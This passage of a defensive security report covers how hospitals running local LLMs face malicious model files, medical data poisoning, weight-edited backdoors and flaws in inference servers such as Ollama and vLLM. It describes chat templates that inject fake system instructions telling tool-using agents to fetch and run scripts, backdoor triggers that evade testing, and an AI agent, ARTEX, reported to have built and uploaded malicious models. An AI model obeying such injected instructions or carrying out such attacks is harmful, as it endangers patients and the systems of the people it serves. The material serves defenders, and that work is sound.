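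JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the models. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the agent's test run published the agent's own API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account released a model with no weights. It contained no pickle for a scanner to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code searched for the storage folders and database settings of what looks like one particular model-serving platform.

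Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. The case is better evidence that such attempts now take little effort to make and repeat than that anyone was harmed.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, starting with a malicious dataset that exploited a remote-code loader and a template flaw. But the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

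### How common are malicious models?

In the best available count, Düzgün's scan for Malspark on 26 November 2026 found malicious GGUF files in five of 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, or about one in 650,000. They had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day.

Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. The figure should be calculated from those repositories alone, which gives a rate of about one in 45,000. The scan analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. It read the beginning and end of the GGUF files but did not download whole models, whose weights came to 2.56 petabytes. A manual review then removed security tests and research samples.

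That count is a minimum. The scan did not examine the weights, and researchers showed in 2021 that malware can be hidden in their least significant digits. The method was designed for GGUF, so it would probably miss a repository like JFrog's second one, which consisted of Python files. The scan covered only Hugging Face on a single day, after the site had removed the fake Privacy Filter and JFrog's 13 repositories. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one malicious file still available from Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads.

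KIberblick also objects to the headline of Düzgün's report, which counts the downloads as "victims". Düzgün writes in the report that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The total was 1,502 on the day of the scan and, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 2,807 by the time of the takedown. These figures don't show how many machines the attackers reached, because in all five cases loading the model was harmless by itself.

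Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. Each file had a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the machine, appended after the last tensor, where loaders never read. The account uploaded the files with clean templates, then changed the templates on 26 November so that the model began each reply with a command for Windows PowerShell. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that if users pasted the command into PowerShell, it looked for the largest GGUF file in their own folders, extracted the trojan and started it. This could work on a laptop that runs Ollama or LM Studio, but it should fail for a radiologist who uses a central server through a browser, because her workstation has no model file.

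The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. Düzgün could not recover the script. A chat service that only returns text cannot carry out that instruction, but a hospital would lose that protection if it later gave its model access to tools.

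The average rate is a poor guide to a particular hospital's risk, because attackers choose names that people search for. All five repositories advertised "uncensored" models, meaning versions altered to refuse fewer requests. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. The risk is probably highest for modified or repackaged copies of popular models from unknown accounts, especially in the days after a release, and much lower for files from the original developer.

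### How well the defences work

The easiest defence is a strict rule about file types, which doesn't depend on recognising malware. A hospital can refuse pickles and reject any repository whose configuration contains `auto_map`, unless someone has read the Python files. That would have stopped the fake Qwen model and both of JFrog's. The drawback is that some new models have to wait until the serving software supports their design. GGUF needs one more step, which is to review the template. As Local Model Watch notes, llama.cpp and Ollama can both use a template supplied separately, so engineers can review that one and ignore the one in the download.

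Scanners have a weaker record. In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, found two models on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell, as heise online's *Hugging Face* reported at the time. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* explains that the models got past Picklescan, the site's pickle scanner, because the attackers had compressed them in the 7z format. A year later, when halaali198 found the fake Qwen model, every scanner on the site had either passed it or not yet run. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to the documentation KIberblick cites, so it misses many models small enough to run on a laptop.

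Antivirus programs raised no alert on the Mir2k files either. One trojan was compressed, which removed the patterns that scanners search for, and the other had half a megabyte of filler after it. Düzgün has released a tool, gguf-radar, that looks for suspicious templates and hidden data and can rebuild a clean file. KIberblick did not test it and recommends reading its code first and running it in isolation, because it had been public for only two days. The tool doesn't change the weights, so it would not remove data hidden in their digits, although such data does nothing until another program extracts it. Hospitals should still run scanners because an alarm is informative, although a clean result is weak evidence of safety.

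A sandbox limits the damage when the other checks fail. The hospital opens each new model on a separate machine with no patient data, no stored credentials and no route to the rest of the network, and records what the model's files try to do. In *Malicious ML Model Report* (May 2026), halaali198 identified another malicious model by monitoring it as it ran, and warned against relying only on scanners that inspect files at rest. The ARTEX agent leaked its own keys, which is a good reason to keep credentials off the test machine.

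A test that finds no hostile behavior is limited evidence that a model is safe. The Privacy Filter malware looked for signs of a virtual machine, debugging tools, a small disk or little memory, all of which are typical of sandboxes. A loader that fetches its commands from elsewhere can receive a harmless one on the day of the test. A template may respond only to a phrase that the testers never type. The result also applies only to the version tested; an engineer who examined Mir2k's templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with them. The hospital therefore has to record which files it tested, for example by their hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents), install only those, and test again after every change. A matching hash shows that a file is the one tested, but the file could still be hostile.

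Checking who published the model would have helped in nearly all of these cases. KIberblick recommends starting from the developer's official website and following its link to the repository, instead of searching for the model by name. None of the malicious models described here came from the account of the developer whose work it imitated. For example, "Open-OSS" published the fake Privacy Filter, while the real one is under "openai". The check takes a minute and needs no special tools, but it works only if the developer is honest and their account is secure. It also doesn't rule out a backdoor in the weights, which needs no hostile code.

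## Can a model be altered to give dangerous medical answers?

A model can pass every check for hostile code and still give dangerous answers, because its weights can encode false medical information. In that case, the files contain only numbers, the server runs normally, and no patient data leaves the hospital. The only symptom is a wrong answer, such as a maximum daily dose of paracetamol that is twice the real one. Staff may mistake it for an ordinary LLM error.

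An attacker can make a model give dangerous medical answers by poisoning its training data or by editing its weights after training. Either method can make the model wrong about a subject every time, or only when a backdoor's trigger appears. The evidence comes from experiments, none of them on a live hospital system.

### False articles in the training data

Developers train LLMs largely on text from the public web, so an attacker may be able to poison a model without breaking into any system, by publishing false pages that a developer later collects. Alber and colleagues tested this for medicine in a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. According to TechSpot, they started with the Pile, a public training dataset, and chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They used GPT-3.5 to write convincing misinformation about these topics, added it to copies of the Pile,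 and trained models on those copies.

The researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with misinformation. The models gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful ones on other medical subjects. The researchers then reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, and over 7% of the answers still contained incorrect information. An unaltered model also makes mistakes, so the increase over its error rate is more informative. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% rise in harmful completions. Carew, summarising the study for clinicians, gives a P value of 0.038, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in a hundred. The effect at 0.001% is therefore modest, and the evidence for it is fairly thin and comes from a single dataset.

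The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so the benchmarks did not reveal the damage. Further training to follow instructions did not repair it. The researchers estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost under $100 to write. The attacker would also have to get the articles into the dataset. NYU Langone describes one way to do this, which is to put them in invisible parts of web pages just before a known collection date.

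### Poisoned fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses far less data than the original training, so an attacker who controls some of the fine-tuning data has more influence. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested this with real patient notes from MIMIC-III, a research database. They generated harmful answers about the patients that discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary scans, then fine-tuned several models on these answers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on normal answers.

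| How often the model recommended | Llama-3.3 70B, clean data | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned data | GPT-4o, clean data | GPT-4o, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 100% | 13% | 99.5% | 20% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 5% | 95% | 0.5% | 60% |
| A CT scan | 74% | 97% | 75% | 92% |
| An MRI scan | 47% | 98% | 45.5% | 97% |

Benchmark scores barely changed. The GPT-4o version that recommended dangerous drugs scored 80.2% on MedQA, against 80.8% for the clean version. The anti-vaccination version had a larger drop on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, scoring 69.9% against 73.6%. That gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the scores as at the same level. A hospital would probably miss the gap too, because it would have no clean version for comparison.

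These attacks were crude, however. The benchmarked models were trained only on poisoned answers, and the effect weakened as the proportion of poisoned answers in the training data fell. A model that suggests a dangerous drug combination for 95% of patients would also probably be caught on the first day of a clinical pilot.

A backdoor avoids this problem for the attacker because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes a counselling chatbot whose backdoor made it recommend a specific antidepressant. The researchers used between 100 and 500 poisoned samples. The attack worked much more often with 500, which was under 0.6% of the training dialogue. The backdoor left the quality of the counselling largely intact.

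*ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes triggers that the attacker enters from triggers that are common words innocent users type. The second kind seems the greater worry for an on-premises system, because an outsider normally can't type into it. Such a trigger could be a drug's brand name or an ordinary phrase from a discharge letter.

### How much poison does a backdoor need?

Security researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models seem safer because an attacker would need to supply more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained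 ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, which had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The backdoor did not substantially affect that model's scores on standard benchmarks.

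The gap between 250 documents and Alber's 40,000 articles is probably due to the two attacks' different goals. The clean data includes accurate articles that contradict false ones about a common drug, but nothing that contradicts a made-up trigger phrase. However, gibberish is easy to teach, and a clinician would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues did not test medical advice or determine whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would remain after the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data.

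Adding clean data can also bring out a hidden behavior instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

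Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so training can attribute the odd behaviour to either. It favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simple regression model expresses this as

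L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here L is the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out, p and n are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The second figure is close to the 72% that Clarke and colleagues measured, but this does not confirm the formula, because they chose the constants for illustration.

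The result matters to a hospital that combines an outside fine-tuning dataset with its own notes. Engineers who test the outside data by training a model on it alone may find nothing, but the hospital's similarly formatted notes could then supply the missing contrast and activate the backdoor. This risk is extrapolated from small models and mostly harmless behaviours. In the German experiment, unrelated instruction data did not activate the backdoor.

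### Editing the stored weights

An attacker who edits a model's weights needs only a copy of the model and somewhere to publish the altered version, not training data. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes an early demonstration, PoisonGPT, whose creators edited the open model GPT-J to spread misinformation and uploaded it to Hugging Face. An administrator with write access to a hospital's model files could similarly replace a model with an altered version.

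*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) applied the technique to medicine. The technique treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. The layer takes a pattern of numbers k, which represents something like "insulin treats", and multiplies it by its weights W to produce a second pattern v, which leads to "hyperglycaemia" (high blood sugar). The attacker works out the pattern that would lead to "hypoglycaemia" (low blood sugar) instead, then calculates a small change to W that makes k produce that pattern and aims to leave the layer's other associations almost unchanged.

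The edit altered about 1.1% of the weights. Han and colleagues tested it with 1,025 false biomedical statements on four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. The altered models were more likely to give the false completion than the true one, even when the researchers reworded the question, and their longer answers built on the falsehood. After one edit, GPT-J consistently described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not change.

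More recent work has made much smaller edits. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in Microsoft's Phi-2 in under six minutes by changing about 0.0002% of its parameters, or roughly 5,600 out of 2.78 billion. On eight reference prompts, the altered model's first choice for the next token matched the original's at every position tested. But eight prompts is a very small test, and the backdoor produced only a short marker word. Making a model argue convincingly for a wrong dose may take a larger edit.

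### Eight scenarios that have not happened

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), a framework published in a JMIR journal, draws on 41 security studies to construct eight scenarios of how these attacks might work in practice. In one, an insider adds 100 to 200 biased examples to the feedback used to adapt a clinical model, which then favours certain drugs. In another, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months, so that a model later trained on the records learns to misjudge heart complaints. In a third, an attacker poisons a vendor's model before 50 to 200 institutions install it.

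Abtahi and colleagues say these attack scenarios are projections, not documented incidents. They rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios, low for three and high for none. A high rating requires direct support from studies relevant to health care. Their estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is expert judgement.

Other parts of the paper are less careful. According to the abstract, several studies demonstrate that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health-care AI, but most of the experiments behind that claim were not clinical. The paper's table of evidence lists one of them under "clinical documentation and diagnosis", although it used standard language datasets, and the row for medical imaging relies mainly on collections of everyday photographs. The framework is therefore useful as a list of places to check, but a hospital can't use it to estimate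 how likely an attack is. The vendor scenario is the most relevant to a hospital that runs a downloaded model unchanged, because the feedback and fake-patient attacks work only if someone trains the model on the hospital's data.

Abtahi and colleagues propose putting the same question to several different models and investigating where they disagree, since one attacker is unlikely to have poisoned them all in the same way. For clinical LLMs, they suggest a group that includes GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, which run in the cloud. A hospital that runs its AI on premises would instead need several open-weight models and the GPUs to run them. Abtahi and colleagues describe the scheme as unvalidated and have not assessed its cost.

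### Why a 1,000-question test can miss a backdoor

Suppose a backdoor makes a model recommend a dangerous dose whenever the prompt contains the name of one rare drug, and that name occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts. The hospital tests the model on 1,000 questions drawn at random from its normal use. Each question has a 0.9999 chance of lacking the name, so the chance that all 1,000 lack it is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. The hospital would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including the name at least once.

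Including the trigger once in a 1,000-question test might not help much to reveal the alteration. One extra wrong answer would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points, while the standard error for a model that scores 80% is about 1.3 points. Someone would have to read that answer and suspect more than an ordinary mistake. A service that handles 2,000 prompts a day would meet the trigger about 73 times a year if it appeared in one of every 10,000 prompts.

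In practice, testing may be somewhat more likely to find a backdoor, because words other than the intended trigger can also set it off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports this for the backdoors it examined. If related words made the trigger ten times as common, the chance of missing it would fall to about 37%. But an attacker can choose a trigger that no earlier test would contain. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger is a system date in 2026, so testers who ran the model with a 2025 date would have seen nothing wrong.

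### What detection can do

The most reliable way to check for edited weights is to compare them with a trusted copy. Han and colleagues suggest comparing the hash of the official weights with that of the copy in use. Tanveer points out that the expected hash has to come from a trustworthy source, since an attacker who publishes an altered model can publish a matching hash beside it. Signed weights address this problem.

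Hashes are less useful for modified models, because a compressed or fine-tuned version never matches the original, even if its maker is honest. A hospital that needs a compressed model can avoid this problem by downloading the official weights and compressing them itself. Engineers can check a fine-tuned model by subtracting the original weights and looking for unusual changes. In Tanveer's Phi-2 test, the edit stood out clearly in this comparison. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned fine-tuning left larger extreme values in the added weights than clean fine-tuning. Neither comparison helps if the original developer trained on poisoned data, because the trusted copy is then poisoned too.

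Clinical test sets are better at finding errors that occur every time. A few dozen questions about drug interactions, vaccines and maximum doses would have exposed Yang's models, although exam benchmarks did not. Goh and colleagues recommend cases that resemble the department's own patients, and argue that multi-step reasoning tasks are more likely to expose a poisoned model's faulty logic. That seems plausible for false facts, but a backdoored model can reason normally until the trigger appears in its input.

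The hospital should also test the model on the software and settings that staff will use. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) describes backdoors that stay hidden when the model runs normally and appear when the serving software optimises it for speed. In one test task, the model judged whether a treatment was safe, and the backdoor was designed to make it approve unsafe ones.

Backdoor scanners look for the trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner, called Trigger in the Haystack, prompts the model to reproduce them. It then collects recurring phrases and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and its attention (the weight it gives to each part of the prompt). According to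 *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

This is a good result, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, while Magdeburg's hospital service runs one with 90 billion. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found none of the leaked text the scanner relies on, even in a backdoored adapter (a small set of added weights) that responded to its trigger every time.

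Other methods don't depend on leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding the general subject of a trigger. When the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. A human investigator would still have to interpret these phrases. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, which were in small models. Khilar's method failed when the attacker trained the model specifically to evade it.

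Tanveer's own scanner shows how hard it is to confirm that a model is clean. It labelled four of five altered models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". But it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a hospital that rejected every suspicious model would reject all the clean ones too.

If a scanner finds a backdoor, replacing the model is safer than trying to repair it. Goh and colleagues cite research from Anthropic in which backdoors survived the usual safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, was better at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown, but this has been shown only in the models tested.

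A hospital can also check each answer as the model produces it, which works whatever caused the error. Alber and colleagues built a program that picks out medical statements and compares them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in their test, and 81.3% of its alarms were correct. Harmful answers would probably be rarer in everyday use, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The method also checks only general medical facts. It could flag a claim that insulin treats low blood sugar, but not a simplified CT report that leaves out a patient's tumour.

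## How can the inference server be broken into?

An attacker can break into an inference server by sending a request that its software handles unsafely. Some flaws let the attacker run commands on the machine with a single request, and others let the attacker copy patients' text from its memory. Unlike the flaws that a hostile repository triggers, these do not require anyone at the hospital to load a bad model. The attacker needs a network connection to the server but often does not need a password.

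### Why serving software is a soft target

Serving software is young and changes quickly. Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed a serious flaw that NVD published on 2 February 2026. By 22 September, the project had reached 0.30.0, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). That is about one new version number every two weeks, which is hard to keep up with for a hospital that validates each version before clinical use. The software also reads model files, images and video, which have complicated formats, and a mistake in the code that reads them can expose the whole machine.

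Many of these programs don't require a login. Ollama's API has no password, so anyone who can reach it can list, use, download, copy or create models. The security company Intruder scanned a million exposed services and found the same default in many self-hosted AI projects (*We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services*, The Hacker News, 2026). One chatbot showed a user's full conversation history to any visitor.

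A reachable server may still require a login. Help Net Security's *AIMap* (2026) describes a scanning tool that checks for this by requesting each server's list of models. The tool treats a server as open if it returns the list and as protected if it returns an error code for missing credentials. It cannot yet recognise a server that protects some addresses but leaves others open. This gap matters for vLLM, whose secret key covers only some of its addresses.

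Hospitals can add the missing login by putting a gateway in front of the model, but attackers can break into gateways too. LiteLLM, a popular gateway, passes requests to many models and stores the keys for them. Two of its test functions let anyone with a valid key run any command, even if the key had minimal rights. BadHost, a separate flaw in a web component that LiteLLM uses, could remove the need for a key. In June 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw in the test functions, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). Nobody has published details of the attacks or shown that they also used BadHost. LiteLLM fixed the test functions in version 1.83.7. A hospital that runs a gateway has to patch it as urgently as the server behind it, and can block test functions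 that its staff never use.

### Bleeding Llama in three requests

The data security company Cyera found a flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, and named it Bleeding Llama. The flaw lets anyone who can reach the API copy parts of the server's memory.

Ollama can build a new model from an uploaded GGUF file and convert the weights to a different precision. The file begins with a description of its tensors, including their dimensions, followed by the weights. Before version 0.17.1, Ollama used the description to work out how many weights to read and did not check that the file held that many. If the description gave dimensions for a million weights and the file held a thousand, the conversion read the thousand and then whatever the program had stored next in memory. Ollama is written mostly in Go, which normally stops a program that reads past the end of its data, but the conversion code used a package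 that bypasses this protection.

Ollama then saved the result as a new model, with other people's data where the weights should be. Most conversions discard precision and would have garbled the text, but Cyera found one that preserved the text exactly. To retrieve the file, the attacker gave the model a name that included a destination, and Ollama's ordinary feature for publishing models uploaded the file there.

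In the demonstration in Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), three people chatted with a Llama 3.1 model from their own machines while an attacker sent the requests. The stolen file contained users' prompts, system prompts (standing instructions that an application gives its model) and environment variables, settings where administrators often keep passwords and keys. The uploaded file had listed its size as a million numbers. At two bytes each, that is about 2 MB, or roughly a thousand pages of plain text, although much of the memory would hold data other than text.

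In a hospital, the leaked memory could include a radiologist's CT report, a colleague's discharge letter and the password for a connected database. The attacker can't choose whose text comes back but can probably repeat the requests until they get something useful.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official record of the flaw, suggests that anyone who cannot update at once restrict access to the API, add a login and limit outgoing connections. Together with the update, these measures let the hospital stop the attack at each request.

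| Request | What happens | A control that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The attacker sends a file that declares more data than it contains | A proxy that forwards only chat requests |
| Create | The conversion copies neighbouring memory into a new model | Ollama 0.17.1 or later, which checks the declared size against the file |
| Push | The server sends the new model to the attacker's registry | Default-deny egress |

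MITRE's suggested login covers only create and push requests. An outsider could still upload files and perhaps fill the disk, so a proxy that forwards only chat requests is better.

The egress rule also has to cover connections inside the hospital. An attacker who controls a ward workstation could use it as the registry, so the data would reach them without crossing the hospital's outer firewall. Even if the push fails, the new model stays on the server's disk with patient text in it. Engineers who find such a model should treat the file as PHI and keep a protected copy as evidence before deleting the original.

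Sources disagree about how exposed Ollama is by default. Cyera says it listens on all network interfaces, while according to MITRE's record it listens only on the local machine. Containers may explain some of the disagreement. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Ollama's own example for Docker, a common container program, makes the port reachable from other machines. Docker also routes this traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, so the port can stay open even after an administrator blocks it in ufw. On a laptop with a standard installation, other machines normally can't send requests to Ollama. A central server has to accept connections from other machines, but Ollama can still listen only locally if the proxy runs on the same server.

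When MITRE published the record in May 2026, more than two months after the fix, CISA's assessment in it listed no known exploitation.

### When the input is an image or a video

vLLM's most serious flaw for a radiology or dermatology department is CVE-2026-22778, which affects versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. An attacker uses two mistakes together to run commands on the server.

Operating systems place a program's data at random locations in memory, so that an attacker who manages to overwrite some of it doesn't know which locations to target. This defence is called address space layout randomisation. When vLLM received an invalid image, its image library produced an error message that contained a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the sender. According to NVD, the leaked address reduced the number of locations an attacker had to try from 4 billion to about eight.

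The other mistake is in a decoder for JPEG 2000, an image compression format, in the libraries vLLM uses for video. A crafted video makes the decoder write past the end of its allotted memory. An attacker who knows the location can use this to take control of the program. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* describes an attack in which the request contains only a link to the video, which the server then downloads and decodes. Red Hat scores the flaw 9.8 out of 10 because exploiting it requires no login or user action. Red Hat offers no mitigation that meets its standards, so the remedy is to update.

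A company that uses its model only for text can switch off image input, but a hospital may have chosen its model because it accepts images. Magdeburg's service, for instance, runs a model that can read them. Hospital staff handle photographs from patients, scans from other hospitals, ultrasound clips and endoscopy videos every day, and much of this material comes from outside. The hospital also can't ban JPEG 2000 altogether, because DICOM, the standard format for medical images, allows it.

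Some of these sources are less dangerous because the published attack requires the attacker to see the server's error message to learn the address. Someone who hides a crafted video on a disc from another clinic would not see the message and would probably have to guess the address, with a good chance of crashing the server instead. A compromised ward workstation is a greater concern because it can both send files and read the replies.

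If a department needs only still images, its proxy can refuse video and links, which would block the route that Red Hat describes. Default-deny egress would stop the server from fetching a video from the internet, but the server could still decode one sent from inside the hospital. A department that needs video could use a separate machine to convert every incoming file to plain images and pass only those to the server. That machine would then decode any hostile file, but it would hold no other users' prompts or passwords.

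Hospitals that buy vLLM as part of a supported product also depend on the supplier to pass on the fix. The flaw's NVD entry did not list updates for version 3.3 of Red Hat's packaged inference server until 29 June 2026, almost five months after the flaw became public.

### Ports meant only for other servers

Large installations split inference across several programs or machines, which exchange data through ports that users never see. Developers often assume that only trusted machines can reach these ports.

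LMCache is open-source software that stores KV caches and shares them between servers such as vLLM. On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw in the mode where LMCache runs as a separate program. Its port required no login, and one type of message contained pickle, a format that can run code when opened. LMCache unpacked the pickle before checking what type of message had arrived, so an attacker could run commands by sending a single message. In the official containers, those commands ran as root, the most powerful account on a Linux system.

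By default, the port accepts connections only from the same machine. Operators open it to others when they want several machines to share a cache, and LMCache's own Kubernetes example listened on every network interface, according to The Hacker News. The flaw had been present since version 0.3.9, released in October 2025, and no fixed version was available on the day it was disclosed.

The first safe version of LMCache is 0.5.6, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a vulnerability listing dated 16 October. That version replaces pickle with a format that can contain only approved types of data, and its containers no longer run as root. Parts of the listing are machine-written, so a hospital should confirm the version in the project's own release notes. Updating does not reveal whether someone has already attacked the server, and JFrog's advisory gave operators no way to check. If other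 machines could reach the port, the safest course is to rebuild the server and replace the credentials stored on it.

Developers of other inference servers have made the same mistake. Oligo Security found it in software from Meta and NVIDIA and in vLLM and SGLang, according to BeyondMachines' *"ShadowMQ" exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks, enables remote code execution*, which attributes it to rushed development and copying between projects. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes a case in SGLang's image and video generation module that attackers could exploit without logging in. NVD's *CVE-2026-76850* explains that LMDeploy, another inference server, checked the type of each message only after unpacking the pickle, when any hostile code had already run.

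Careful configuration does not always keep a port private. vLLM has an option that sets the private network address for one of these internal connections, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* records that the port still listened on every interface, because the underlying PyTorch component used the address only for outgoing connections. PyTorch's developers considered this intended behaviour, and vLLM had to work around it. An administrator who had followed the documentation would have believed the port was private. Trying to connect from a different machine, such as a ward workstation, shows which ports are reachable from there.

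### How many servers are open to the internet?

Counts of exposed AI servers range from thousands to hundreds of thousands, mainly because they measure different things. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys published in January 2026, counted every Ollama host seen during 293 days of scanning and found 175,108 in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Over half of all the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections. These often change their address, so the total may count some computers more than once.

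The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers in a single-day scan on 10 November 2026. The difference between this count and the earlier one does not mean that exposure fell by 96%. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 also warned that counts should exclude likely decoys, which researchers set up to attract attackers.

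Other totals cover different software. Censys counted 267,915 addresses running at least one of 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up from 164,088 nine months earlier. But *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) shows that 113,926 of them ran n8n, a workflow automation tool that is not an inference server. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports 36,769 exposed AI services, of which only 2% had a login at the web level. Cyera reports roughly 300,000 Ollama servers but does not explain how it counted them.

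Rapid7's scan is more informative about what happens to an open server. On 4,209 of the 7,675, or 54.8%, the list of models contained traces of strangers. Cornelißen gives the breakdown, in which one server can appear several times:

| Trace in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Marker names, some including the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models loaded from a bare numerical address | 1,817 |
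| Models from temporary tunnels or throwaway registries | 1,721 |
| Models with the names of well-known commercial ones, probably small models renamed | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to files such as password lists | 55 |

When a server downloads a model from a stranger's address, the stranger learns that the server accepts commands and can make outgoing connections, both of which a later attack could use. But Rapid7 only read the lists, and did not establish that anyone had stolen data, or whether the 55 servers with file paths ran a version vulnerable to that attack.

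Some intruders want free computing power. According to The Hacker News, Pillar Security investigated a criminal service that searched for open Ollama and vLLM servers, tested the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount. A hospital's GPU would be worth hijacking for this purpose even if the intruder had no interest in patients.

These scans provide very little evidence about servers inside hospital networks. A scanner on the internet can't detect a machine behind a hospital's firewall, and the published totals don't separate hospitals from hobbyists. The 54.8% applies to servers that anyone in the world could use, so it isn't an estimate of how many hospital servers someone has tampered with. The missing login is also a risk inside a hospital, because an intruder on any machine that can reach the API could do what strangers did to the exposed servers, and no outside researcher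 would notice.

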